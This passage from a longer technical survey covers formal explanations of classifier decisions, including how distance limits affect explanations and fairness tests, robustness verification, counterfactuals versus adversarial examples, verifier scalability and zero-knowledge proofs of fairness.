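In this example, the number of abductive explanations falls from two to one as the distance grows. This contradicts Huang and Marques-Silva's remark, just before the example, that the number never falls. Izza and colleagues reworded the remark in 2024 to refer to sets that need not be minimal. The new version is true of sets that can change the decision but false of sufficient sets. A result in the same paper shows that increasing the distance can remove sufficient sets but never add them, and in the example their number falls from three within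 distance 0.5 to one within distance 1.

The number can also go up and down repeatedly. This happens with the three-feature classifier and the input (1, 1, 1) if l∞ replaces l₁:

| l∞ distance | Contrastive explanations | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/3 | None | The empty set |
| Over 1/3, up to 0.4 | {x₁, x₂, x₃} | {x₁}, {x₂}, {x₃} |
| Over 0.4, up to 0.5 | {x₁, x₂}, {x₁, x₃} | {x₁}, {x₂, x₃} |
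| Over 0.5, up to 1 | {x₁} | {x₁} |
| Over 1, up to 2 | {x₁}, {x₂, x₃} | {x₁, x₂}, {x₁, x₃} |
| Over 2 | {x₁}, {x₂}, {x₃} | {x₁, x₂, x₃} |

At a distance just above 1/3, the class changes only if x₁ falls while x₂ and x₃ both rise, so fixing any one of the three prevents the change. "Because of x₂" is therefore a correct explanation of the decision at 0.35. At 0.75, x₂ plays no part in any explanation, but at 1.5 it appears in one again. The explanations thus depend partly on which distance is chosen and how it is measured.

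### Fairness within a distance

This dependence on distance affects the fairness tests differently. A decision is biased if changing only protected features can change it. A larger distance allows more such changes, so it can reveal bias but never remove it. For universal fairness, which requires that no explanation contain a protected feature, a larger distance can make a decision either pass or fail. If x₂ is the protected feature in the table above, the decision fails the universal test at distance 0.35, passes at 0.75 and fails again at 1.5.

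An explanation that contains a protected feature still proves that the whole classifier is biased. The earlier proof started with an input of a different class and changed some of its protected values to match the explained person's, which produced two inputs that differ only in protected features but get different classes. This change can only bring the input closer to the person, so both inputs stay within the distance.

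When an explanation covers only inputs within a given distance, leaving out the protected features shows only that changing them within that distance does not affect the decision. Suppose a dataset records gender as 0 or 1 and the l∞ distance is 0.1. No input within that distance has a different gender, so gender cannot appear in any explanation, even if the classifier refuses every woman. The fairness query avoids this problem because it lets the protected features take any of their values.

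### What does an explanation add to a robustness check?

A robustness check shows whether an adversarial example exists and usually gives one if it does. A contrastive explanation also identifies which features an attacker would need to control. An abductive explanation identifies which features a defender could secure to rule out every attack within the given distance. Huang and Marques-Silva describe an abductive explanation as a minimal reason for the model not to have an adversarial example.

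Izza and colleagues give a three-feature example in which the contrastive explanations within l₁ distance 1 are {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}, so an attacker has to change x₂ and one other feature. The abductive explanations are {x₂} and {x₁, x₃}, so a lender could block every attack within this distance by verifying x₂ alone, for example by checking a salary with the employer. Within distance 1.5, however, an attacker can succeed by changing only x₁ or only x₃, so verifying x₂ no longer helps.

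*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) also looks for the smallest contrastive explanations, which identify the fewest features an attacker needs to change. Knowing these features is more useful for tabular data than for images, because a bank can verify a salary but there is seldom a way to verify a single pixel.

A distance-restricted explanation is empty if the model is robust within the chosen distance, so an explanation that lists any features proves that the model is not robust at that distance. To learn why the model made a robust decision, a user has to increase the distance until an adversarial example appears.

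### Can anyone prove that a model is robust?

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that attempts to prove robustness are misguided. They begin with *global robustness*, the requirement that any two inputs within distance ε of each other get the same class:

∀v, ∀x: distance(x, v) ≤ ε → κ(x) = κ(v)

No useful classifier with real-valued features meets this requirement for any ε above 0. As in the earlier argument about changing one feature at a time, a series of permitted steps can turn any input into one of a different class, so the class must change at one of the steps.

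Every such classifier therefore also has inputs at which it is not locally robust. Izza and Marques-Silva illustrate this with a one-feature classifier trained on five examples. It switches from class 0 to class 1 at a feature value of about 0.6946. The nearest training example is 0.7, so the classifier would pass a robustness test on the training data at distances below about 0.0054. But at the switching point, it is not robust at any distance.

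They confirmed the result on 13 binarized neural networks, a simplified kind of network that solvers can handle at larger sizes. The networks had between 1,100 and 6,244 neurons and classified digits or small photographs. For every network, a solver found two neighbouring inputs with different classes, usually within seconds, even at the smallest meaningful distance. The theorem guarantees that such pairs exist, so finding them shows how well the solver handles large networks, not that these networks are unusually fragile. The solver could also choose any inputs, including images that look like noise.

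Izza and Marques-Silva draw a stronger conclusion from this, that any result declaring a network robust in the annual competition for neural network verifiers must be wrong. The competition tests robustness at inputs sampled from datasets. Their criticism is fair if someone treats success on a sample as proof about the whole model. But a proof that there is no adversarial example near one input remains true of that input, even if there are adversarial examples near others. Izza and Marques-Silva themselves recommend using robustness checkers to compute distance-restricted explanations, which depends on this kind of local proof.

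Their criticism of certification needs a similar qualification. They quote a definition that calls a classifier certifiably robust if, for any input, one can easily guarantee a constant prediction "within some set around" it. Their formal version uses the same distance for every input, a requirement no classifier can meet. If the distance may vary, the one-feature classifier fails only at the point where its class changes. Every other input has some distance within which its class is constant, though that distance is tiny for inputs near that point.

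Other researchers accept that plain global robustness is impossible and change the definition. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds an extra class that means "cannot certify", which the model can return near a boundary. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, keep the original classes but exclude inputs about which the model is unsure. They measure confidence by how far the score of the winning class exceeds the next highest score, and require

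∀x, ∀x′: [confidence(x) ≥ δ ∧ x′ is a permitted change to x] → κ(x′) = κ(x)

Their program looks for the smallest δ that makes this true. For one digit classifier, it found the exact confidence above which blackening a 3×3 square in the middle of the image can never turn a predicted 2 into a 3. Within its three-hour limit, the program can often only narrow δ to a range. The guarantee covers every image, including noise, because nobody has a formal description of the images that matter.

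*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreed definition of "global robustness", so reports of it can mean quite different things. An auditor checking one person's decision can avoid this problem by using a local proof and stating the distance from that person's input within which the proof holds.

### Are counterfactual explanations adversarial examples?

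A counterfactual explanation tells a person what input would have led to a different decision, and an adversarial example fools a model. Yet the same calculation can produce both. Many programs search for an input x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + λ × d′(f(x′), y)

where x is the original input, f is the model and y is the output that the user or attacker wants. The first term keeps x′ close to x, the second pushes the model's output towards y, and λ sets the balance between them. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identified conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent, and derived limits on how far apart their results can be.

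Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, conclude that explanations and adversarial examples are formally the same and differ only in what the features mean to people. People can understand a change in salary as the reason for a decision, but not a list of altered pixels.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disagrees, arguing that the two concepts differ even if one program can find both. An image classifier that always gave the correct answer would still have counterfactuals, because for any picture of a 3 there is a closest picture that it would classify as something else, such as a 9. But it would have no adversarial examples, because it would never misclassify a picture.

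Freiesleben's main distinction is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or not. A woman whose loan application fails might learn from a counterfactual that she would have succeeded with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. If she instead gets the loan by claiming to own two more pets than she does, her application is an adversarial example because the model misclassifies it. Searches on images tend to produce adversarial examples because most of the possible images near a given one are unlike anything in the training data, and models are unreliable on such images. Tabular data have fewer features and simpler relationships between them, so the same search more often finds a realistic case that the model classifies correctly.

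The other distinction is that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough. Freiesleben shows why this matters with two records that would both have won the applicant a loan. They are identical except that the more distant one also changes her gender from female to male. Gender makes no difference to the result, but someone who saw only that one would think it did. Contrastive explanations avoid this error because they are minimal, leaving out any feature that did not need to change.

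The similarity of the two searches is useful in training. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) generates counterfactuals while a model is learning. It trains the model to resist candidates from partway through the search, which it uses as adversarial examples, and also trains it so that the finished counterfactuals resemble real data. This reduced the paper's measure of how implausible the counterfactuals were by up to 90% and made the models more robust.

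Under Freiesleben's definition, a solver alone cannot recognise an adversarial example, because it has no access to the correct answers. The theorem about contrastive explanations uses the broader definition, which counts any nearby input with a different class. Suppose a bank lends to everyone who earns at least €30,000. Applicants who earn €29,999 and €30,000 get different decisions, so the rule is not robust to a change of one euro, but both decisions may be correct. It is also unclear whether the network misclassified the altered image of the handwritten 5 from 2019. The researchers whitened the pixels that they expected to distinguish it from a 6, so the network was wrong only if a person would still read the altered image as a 5.

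## How large a model can be explained with a guarantee?

Programs have computed formal explanations for decision trees, ensembles of trees trained on tabular data, and image classifiers with up to about 17 million parameters. For the largest of these classifiers, one explanation takes more than an hour to compute and contains hundreds of pixels, and its guarantee covers only small changes to the image. The amount of computation depends mainly on how hard it is to check whether the decision can change while certain features stay fixed. It also depends on whether the user wants any one explanation, the smallest one, or a complete list.

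### From decision trees to neural networks

The easiest case is a *linear classifier*, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. A program can calculate how far each feature could push the total towards the threshold. It frees the features with the smallest effects first and stops when freeing another could change the decision. The features still fixed form a smallest possible explanation.

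For a decision tree, the program checks whether an input with the chosen features fixed could reach any leaf that gives a different class. This check takes time proportional to the size of the tree, and the deletion algorithm repeats it once per feature. For a monotonic classifier, each check takes two runs of the model, as in the fairness test described earlier.

An ensemble of trees is harder to explain because its decision depends on a combination of leaves, one from each tree. Three trees with eight leaves each have 512 combinations, which a program can check one by one, but fifty such trees have about 10⁴⁵. Solvers can usually rule out most combinations at once, and the solver checks of boosted trees described earlier took 1.33 seconds or less on average. But in the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the number of trees. Neural networks have the same problem, because each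 neuron can be in one of two modes.

| Model | Is a given set sufficient? | One explanation | A smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Decision tree | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Monotonic classifier | Two runs | Two runs per feature | NP-hard |
| Tree ensemble or neural network | As hard as any problem in co-NP | One such check per feature | In Σ₂ᴾ, and generally harder still |

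A small decision tree can have too many explanations to list. Suppose a lender makes 20 checks in a fixed order, each with a back-up document. At the first failed check, the lender approves the loan if the back-up document for that check is valid and refuses it if not. An applicant who passes every check gets the loan. The tree for this rule has only 41 leaves.

If an applicant has passed every check and has every document, the decision has 20 contrastive explanations, each consisting of one check and its back-up. An abductive explanation must contain one item from each of these 20 pairs, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, abductive explanations. They are all the same size here, but sizes can differ when contrastive explanations overlap. Finding the smallest then means solving a hitting-set problem that is NP-hard even for trees.

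### Complete and incomplete verifiers

For neural networks, researchers usually replace the general solver with a robustness checker, also called a *verifier*. It can return a proof, a counterexample or no answer. A *complete* verifier always returns a proof or a counterexample, given enough time. An *incomplete* verifier may return no answer even when a proof exists.

Incomplete verifiers are fast because they calculate rough bounds on what a network can output. Suppose two neurons both output the value of a feature x, which ranges from 0 to 2. The network approves an applicant if 1 plus the first output minus the second is positive. The two outputs always cancel, so the total is always 1 and x is irrelevant. But a verifier that tracks only the range of each neuron allows for one output being 0 while the other is 2. It calculates that the total lies between −1 and 3, which doesn't rule out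 a refusal.

Splitting the problem into cases tightens the bounds. If the verifier divides the range of x into quarters, the two outputs can differ by at most 0.5 within each quarter. The total is therefore at least 0.5, and the approval is certain. Verifiers for image classifiers usually split on the modes of neurons instead. This procedure, called *branch and bound*, is complete in principle, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. Users therefore set a time limit, which makes the verifier incomplete in practice.

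With an incomplete verifier, the deletion algorithm still gives a sufficient explanation, because it frees a feature only after the verifier proves that doing so cannot change the decision. But the explanation may be larger than necessary, as with the timeouts described earlier. In the example above, it would include x even though x is irrelevant.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* uses a small network trained on breast cancer records with nine features to illustrate the problem. The verifier proves that x₁ to x₅ can vary, finds a counterexample for x₆ and runs out of time on x₇. The usual algorithm then fixes x₇, frees x₈ and runs out of time again on x₉. The resulting explanation is {x₆, x₇, x₉}, but x₇ and x₉ are included only because the verifier ran out of time, so they may not be needed.

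The paper proposes listing x₇ as unresolved but letting it vary during the remaining tests. The verifier then has more inputs to search and finds counterexamples for both x₈ and x₉. The new explanation, {x₆, x₇, x₈, x₉}, is one feature longer, but only x₇ is unresolved.

In such an explanation, a counterexample for a protected feature does not by itself prove that the classifier is biased, because the unresolved features also varied and might have changed the class by themselves. To check, an auditor can restore the protected feature to its original value in the counterexample and run the network again. If the original class returns, two inputs that differ only in the protected feature get different classes, which proves the bias.

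### Time and size for image classifiers

VeriX, a program from 2023, explains image classifiers by testing one pixel at a time. Its successor, VeriX+, tests large groups of pixels and splits a group in half when its test fails. FaVeX, the program in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, also starts with groups, but switches to single pixels once a test of one pixel fails, because it is then unlikely to find large groups of irrelevant pixels. It also reuses the case splits from earlier queries. To find a counterexample, it starts from the input that came closest to being one in the previous search and varies only the pixel it has just freed.

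The table compares the three search strategies, all run with the same verifier. The images are handwritten digits (MNIST, 784 pixels), traffic signs (GTSRB, 1,024 pixels) and photographs (CIFAR-10, 1,024 pixels). The distance is the largest permitted change to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Neurons | Images | Distance | Pixels in explanation (FaVeX) | VeriX strategy | VeriX+ strategy | FaVeX |
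|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Digits | 0.1 | 71 | 183 s | 65 s | 21 s |
| 20 | Traffic signs | 0.05 | 352 | 518 s | 345 s | 26 s |
| 100 | Digits | 0.2 | 83 | 243 s | 146 s | 48 s |
| 100 | Photographs | 0.008 | 204 | 468 s | 198 s | 14 s |
| About 25,000 | Digits | 0.25 | 255 | 1,165 s | 1,027 s | 613 s |
| About 25,000 | Photographs | 0.031 | 462 | 1,288 s | 1,367 s | 1,151 s |
| About 230,000 | Digits | 0.25 | 457 | 7,980 s | 9,165 s | 4,447 s |
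| About 230,000 | Photographs | 0.063 | 733 | 6,869 s | 8,284 s | 6,533 s |

FaVeX's advantage shrinks as the networks grow. It was 34 times as fast as the VeriX strategy for photographs on the 100-neuron network, but only 5% faster on the largest. The figures for the largest network are averages over just three images.

The last four rows use explanations with unresolved pixels. With the largest network, ordinary explanations took about four hours for a digit and seven for a photograph, and the verifier found no counterexamples, so there was no evidence that any particular pixel was needed. Letting unresolved pixels vary cut the times to 74 and 109 minutes, and the verifier found counterexamples for 207 of the 457 pixels in the average digit explanation and 467 of the 733 in the average photograph explanation.

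The two larger networks were probably also easier to explain than ordinary networks of the same size, because their designers had trained them to be provably robust.

### Freeing many pixels at once

*FAME* describes a method that relies mainly on an incomplete verifier and frees many pixels with a single calculation. The method can't just test each pixel separately and free all those that pass, because features that don't affect the decision individually can still affect it together, like Greg's earlier application and work experience in the college admission example.

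The method treats the problem as a budget. For each rival class, the verifier calculates how much ground that class can gain before the network might choose it. It also calculates the most that each pixel could contribute to that gain. A set of pixels is safe to free if its total cost stays within the budget for every rival. Here is an example with two rivals and three pixels:

| Pixel | Cost for rival 1 (budget 10) | Cost for rival 2 (budget 20) | Largest share of a budget |
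|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

The program frees pixel 3 first, because its largest share is the smallest, and then pixel 1. The totals so far are 5 and 11. Freeing pixel 2 would raise the first total to 12, which is over budget, so pixel 2 stays fixed. The program then recalculates the bounds while limiting how many further pixels can change at once, which often lets it free more.

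The researchers compared this method with VeriX+ on four small networks, at distance 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. They also tried using VeriX+ to remove any unnecessary pixels that the new method had left:

| Network | VeriX+ | New method | New method, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 13.9 s | 225 pixels, 8.8 s | 224 pixels, 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 56.7 s | 122 pixels, 5.6 s | 114 pixels, 33.8 s |
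| Signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56.2 s | 333 pixels, 5.3 s | 333 pixels, 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185.0 s | 322 pixels, 7.4 s | 322 pixels, 138.1 s |

On three of the networks, the new method's explanations were smaller on average than those of VeriX+, even though only VeriX+ guarantees minimal explanations. This can happen because a minimal explanation is not necessarily the smallest one.

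These sizes can't be compared directly with FaVeX's. Both papers explain a digit classifier with two hidden layers of ten neurons, but the average explanation has 71 pixels at distance 0.1 in one paper and 225 at distance 0.05 in the other. The larger distance can't account for the smaller explanations, because it makes a guarantee harder to give. The two networks were trained differently, and *FAME* leaves out images for which the decision was robust. Those images have empty explanations, so including them would have lowered its average.

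The largest test in *FAME* used a residual network, a deeper design in which some connections skip layers, to classify photographs at distance 0.008. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. The new method's main search took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor and freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels. The complete procedure adds a step that should only be able to free more pixels, yet its reported average is 241. The explanations therefore contained either about half or about three quarters of the pixels, depending on which average is correct.

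### Guarantees against one chosen class

Some mistakes are more dangerous than others, and Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, give the example of a car that might mistake a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign. Their program, ViTaX, checks only whether the network could score one class, chosen by the user, above its original prediction. It ranks the pixels by their influence on the chosen class's score, then uses binary search to find how many of the top-ranked pixels can change together without that score reaching the predicted class's score. For a digit with 784 pixels, this takes about ten queries.

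ViTaX took 12 seconds for a digit, compared with 700 for VeriX, and 47 seconds for a traffic sign, compared with 1,536. VeriX lists pixels that must stay fixed, while ViTaX lists pixels that may change, so a smaller set is a stronger result for VeriX but a weaker one for ViTaX. Wang and colleagues nevertheless present ViTaX's smaller sets as an advantage, with 121 pixels instead of 472 for digits and 31 instead of 765 for signs. An empty ViTaX set guarantees nothing, and even if only the listed pixels change, the network may switch to a class that the user did not name.

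An incomplete verifier therefore makes ViTaX's sets smaller instead of larger. On one small digit-recognition network, an exact verifier showed that 130 pixels could change, while a faster, approximate one showed this for only 111.

The largest network that Wang and colleagues explained had 693,802 parameters and classified digits. On average, 421 pixels could change by up to 0.1, or 91 pixels by up to 0.22. Each explanation took about a minute.

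### Early work on text classifiers

In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021), La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues computed formal explanations for networks that classify film reviews and tweets as positive or not. Each explanation is a smallest set of words that, if kept fixed, guarantees the classification however the other words vary within given limits. The networks had at most six layers and 20,000 parameters, and the texts had at most 100 words.

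The networks represent each word as a point in space, and if the words outside the explanation could move anywhere in that space, the explanation would usually be the whole text. The limits were therefore necessary. La Malfa and colleagues let each of these words move only within a box around its k nearest neighbours, which tend to be words with a similar effect on the classification. The box also contains points that correspond to no word, so the guarantee covers more than replacements with real words.

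They used this to test for bias. If every explanation contains a protected word, the decision is biased within the permitted changes. This is Darwiche and Hirth's theorem about biased decisions, restricted to nearby inputs. For two film reviews, every explanation contained a proper name, such as an actor's or director's, so the names could affect the verdict. One of these results used boxes around 375 neighbours, so not all the replacements were close substitutes. An auditor could confirm the bias by putting other real names into the review and rerunning the classifier.

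In the experiments, the time needed to find a smallest explanation also varied unpredictably. For one short tweet, the basic hitting-set algorithm did not finish in two hours. A version that first collected many adversarial examples took 25 minutes, and a third algorithm took less than half a second. For another tweet, the version that collected adversarial examples took under three minutes, while the third algorithm took over 15.

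La Malfa and colleagues also checked explanations from Anchors, the heuristic method that looks for rules with few exceptions. The rules had an estimated precision of at least 97%, but at most 12.5% of them guaranteed the classification within the boxes, and for one network none did. The program could repair a rule that lacked a guarantee by adding the fewest words needed for one.

### What larger models lose

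On tabular data, an abductive explanation can guarantee a decision for every applicant who shares two or three facts. For the largest networks above, the guarantee covers only images that look almost the same as the original. Even when the other pixels of a photograph could change by at most 0.008, which few people would notice, an explanation had to fix 204 pixels to guarantee the 100-neuron network's decision.

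The features also become less meaningful. People can understand a loan refusal explained by "you are unemployed", but not an image classification explained by a list of 733 pixels. An image classifier also has no input for gender. If it treats photographs of men and women differently, the difference depends on patterns across many pixels, so an auditor can't mark any one pixel as protected. Text is somewhat easier to audit because names and pronouns are separate inputs, but other words can also reveal a person's gender.

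None of these experiments used a large language model. Such models have billions of parameters and a different design from the simple networks that verifiers handle best. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* says that extending its approach to other designs requires better verifiers, and that language may require substantial changes to the method. An auditor would also have to define the decision, for example by reducing a model's written assessment of a job candidate to "recommend" or "reject". The deletion algorithm would then need a proof for every word in the prompt, and each proof would have to cover every permitted replacement of all the words already freed.

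### Are the tools themselves correct?

A proof is useful to an auditor only if the program that produced it works correctly. *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (2025) tested PyXAI, a publicly available program for computing formal explanations, and found incorrect explanations on most of the datasets it examined. The errors were not in the theory of abductive explanations, but a program that implements the theory can still translate the model wrongly, mishandle the solver's answer or stop too early.

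Some methods called "formal" give weaker guarantees than the word suggests. For their larger networks, Wang and colleagues used the CP-Star checker, and the paper they cite for it describes a probabilistic analysis. On a small network, CP-Star accepted sets of 130.3 pixels on average, while the exact verifier accepted 129.7. A sound checker can't accept more pixels than an exact one that runs to completion, so CP-Star probably accepted some unsafe sets.

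Rounding can also undermine a proof. Verifiers usually reason about exact numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again, so

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000

comes out as 0 instead of 1. If a model approved applicants whose result was above 0.5, a proof about the exact formula would guarantee an approval that the deployed model would refuse. The errors in real networks are usually far smaller, so they matter mainly when two classes have almost equal scores. Verifiers make rounding errors of their own unless they round every bound in the safe direction. A single decision tree largely avoids the problem because it only compares features with thresholds.

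An auditor can check some results without trusting the tool. Running the deployed model on a counterexample is enough to test it. To test an abductive explanation, the auditor can run the model on many random inputs that match the explanation and lie within its stated distance. If the model assigns any of them a different class, the explanation is wrong, but finding no such input doesn't prove it correct. For stronger evidence, the auditor can repeat the query with a second solver, or use a SAT solver that writes out its proof so that a much simpler program can check each step.

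## What does an audit need that a formal explanation cannot supply?

A formal explanation can prove how a model reaches a decision. An audit also needs access to the model, a judgement about which features to protect, people who know how to act on the result, and facts about the world that the model does not contain. Cryptography partly solves the access problem, because a company can now prove some facts about a small or medium-sized neural network without revealing its weights.

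### Why queries cannot prove fairness

A solver needs the model or an exact formula for it. Outside auditors can often only submit inputs and see the decisions. That access may be enough to check one decision for bias, but not to prove that a whole model ignores a protected feature.

Suppose an auditor has sent a lender's model a finite number of applications, and all the answers fit a model κ that ignores gender. Let κ′ be a model that differs from κ only at z, where z is any application the auditor has not tried. Since κ gives z the same decision as the matching application from the other gender, κ′ gives the two different decisions and is biased. Both models give the same answer to every query the auditor made, so the answers cannot prove which one the lender uses. Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help, because the auditor would make the same queries with either model.

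A proof therefore requires a query for every possible input. This is impossible if a feature such as income can take infinitely many values, and even 30 yes/no features allow about 1.07 billion inputs. Abductive explanations have the same problem. Four queries can confirm that {E, W} guarantees Greg's admission, but an explanation that leaves out 30 yes/no features would need about a billion. Knowing the form of the model can reduce the number of queries. For example, two are enough to check a decision by a monotonic classifier, but the auditor can only know that it is monotonic by seeing the model or trusting the lender.

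Queries can still support a statistical estimate. Suppose an auditor draws n applicants at random, changes only the gender of each, and finds that no decision changes. If changing gender would alter the decision for a share p of applicants, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. With 3,000 applicants, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that changing gender would alter less than about 0.1% of decisions in the population sampled. Even this assumes that the lender answers the auditor with the same model it uses for customers.

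### Proving facts about a hidden model

Companies keep their models secret because the models are valuable and can leak information about the training data. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, a company can convince others that a statement about a secret is true without revealing anything else about the secret. The company first publishes a *commitment*, a code computed from the model's weights. The code does not reveal the weights, and the company cannot later present different weights as the ones used to compute it. Every proof refers to this commitment, so customers can check that the company uses the same model for everyone.

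Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, designed a system that issues a certificate with each decision. For an input v, the certificate is a distance ε such that

∀x: distance(x, v) ≤ ε → κ(x) = κ(v)

where the distance counts only the unprotected features. This combines the fairness and robustness queries, because the protected features can take any value while the others change slightly. Even a tiny ε proves that the decision is unbiased.

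To find ε, FairProof fixes the protected features at one combination of values and calculates how far the other features can move before the class changes. It repeats this for every combination and reports the smallest distance. The result is valid only if all the starting points have the same class, but the paper's outline of the algorithm does not include a check for this. Without that check, a network that approved every man and refused every woman would get an unlimited certificate, because no movement within either group changes the class. A customer could check this by asking for a proved decision for each combination of protected values.

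The number of regions FairProof may have to examine grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that proves robustness for much larger networks. It uses an incomplete verifier that encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines. The company searches for suitable lines in private and proves only that they are valid, which takes much less computation than proving every step of the search. For a neuron whose output follows a smooth S-shaped curve, the proof checks each line at no more than four points: the two ends of the neuron's range and the two places where the curve has the same slope as the line. If the line is on the correct side of the curve at these points, it is on the correct side across the whole range.

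PANDA's guarantee applies to a version of the network with rounded numbers, and Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of rounding but did not prove that it is harmless. The timings come from versions of the cryptographic protocols that do not hide the weights, although Zhong and colleagues estimate that hiding them would increase the time by only a small factor. Because the verifier is incomplete, a failed attempt to prove robustness does not show that the network is fragile.

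The same approach could in principle prove a distance-restricted abductive explanation. The company would find the explanation in private, then prove that the network is robust when the features in the explanation stay fixed. One such proof would show that the features are sufficient. To show that the explanation is also minimal, the company would need to prove for each of these features that the class can change when that feature is freed.

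Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, address group fairness instead. They combine a network's hidden weights with public statistics about two groups, such as census figures for average income. In a model that simply adds up weighted features, the groups' average scores differ by

w₁δ₁ + … + wₘδₘ

where wᵢ is the weight of feature i and δᵢ is the difference between the groups' averages for it. Each layer of a neural network can stretch such differences, so FairZK calculates how much stretching is possible and proves an upper limit on the final gap. The true gap may be smaller, and the limit holds only if the statistics describe the people who actually apply.

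A company can also prove that it computed an explanation honestly. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) does this for the heuristic method LIME. The company and the customer each supply a random number, which together determine which altered copies of the input LIME uses, so the company cannot pick copies that hide discrimination. The proof shows that the company ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but not that LIME's answer is right. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a company could still train a biased model to produce harmless-looking explanations.

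| System | What it proves | Largest neural network tested | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | Protected features cannot affect one decision | 10 hidden neurons | 1.2 minutes on average for German Credit |
| ExpProof | The company ran LIME correctly | 32 hidden neurons | Up to 1.5 minutes with standard LIME |
| FairZK | The gap between two groups is below a limit | 47 million parameters | 5.7 minutes |
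| PANDA | Small changes cannot alter one decision | 2.9 million parameters | 3.8 to 5.6 minutes |

Checking a proof is much faster than producing it. ExpProof's checks take about a tenth of a second, and PANDA's take 10 to 14 seconds for its largest networks.

Zero-knowledge proofs that an output came from a particular model are not close to routine use with the largest AI models. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four vendors and found that none offers them. It estimates that the proofs would cost orders of magnitude more than is commercially viable for such models. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that takes 15 minutes on graphics processors to prove that one output came from a language model with 13 billion parameters. Such a proof does not show that the output is fair.

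### Who decides which features to protect?

A solver takes the list of protected features as input, and the verdict can depend on that list. Bob's admission, for example, was biased only if the auditor protected both his gender and his hometown. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* discusses how to draw up the list. If gender is protected, it seems natural to also protect maternity leave. But Cooper and Bousdira warn against protecting every feature linked to a protected one. A person must have a job to be on maternity leave, but that link alone does not justify protecting employment.

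One suggestion is to use a *causal graph*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An auditor would follow the arrows from gender and protect every feature they lead to. Gender is one cause of being on maternity leave, so leave becomes protected. Employment is also a cause of leave, but it stays unprotected because no arrows lead to it from gender. A classifier passes if it can be written as a function of the unprotected variables alone.

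This rule can also be too strict. If gender influences people's occupations and occupation influences income, a lender could not consider income. Some researchers therefore make an exception for *resolving variables*, which a protected feature influences in a way that practitioners accept as non-discriminatory. Cooper and Bousdira leave it to experts in each field to decide which variables qualify. Someone must also draw the graph correctly, since a missing arrow could leave a feature unprotected.

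An auditor who is unsure whether a feature should be protected can add it to the list of protected features and run the unawareness test. Adding a feature only adds to the pairs of people that the solver compares, so a model that passes with the longer list also passes with the shorter one. If the model passes only with the shorter list, people have to decide whether it may use the disputed feature.

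Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2024), in *Identifying Reasons for Bias*, propose a method that needs no list in advance. It takes a person who received a negative decision and finds the five most similar people in the data, counting the features on which they differ. Each of the person's feature values is a possible reason for the decision and starts with a weight of 1. The weight falls if similar people with a different value received a positive decision:

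weight = 1 / (1 + total strength of the objections)

The strength of an objection depends on how many of the similar people support it. The value with the lowest final weight is the suggested reason.

In one example, a model predicts a low income for a Black local-government employee with a bachelor's degree. It predicts a high income for five similar people, all of them white. Two of them work in the private sector, and three have a different level of education. The objections to race add up to about 2.44, which gives race a weight of 0.29, compared with 0.39 for education and 0.48 for type of employer. Race has the lowest weight, so it is the suggested reason.

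Waller and colleagues tried the method on 7,252 people for whom a simple model trained on the Adult data predicted a low income. Being female was a leading reason in 595 cases and being male in 130. Being Black was a leading reason in 245 cases and being white in 86, although 86% of the people in the dataset are white. The method found no reason for 70% of the people, because all five similar people received the same prediction.

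That blind spot can hide obvious discrimination. In another test, the researchers gave everyone a random yes/no feature and used a classifier that based its decisions only on that feature. The method identified the feature for only 56.4% of the people refused. It missed the rest because the five similar people it compared each of them with had been refused for the same reason. Comparing each person with 15 others raised the figure to 85.3%. A fairness query would have detected the bias in every case, but only if the auditor had known to specify that feature as protected. An auditor could therefore use the method to suggest features and a solver to test them. Neither can determine whether a lender is entitled to consider a feature such as education.

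### Can people use the result?

A correct explanation can still mislead the person who receives it. Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, describe a woman who earns €50,000 a year and cannot get a loan. The bank tells her that she would have got it if she earned €100,000. This is true, but it leaves out that a man earning €50,000 would have got the loan.

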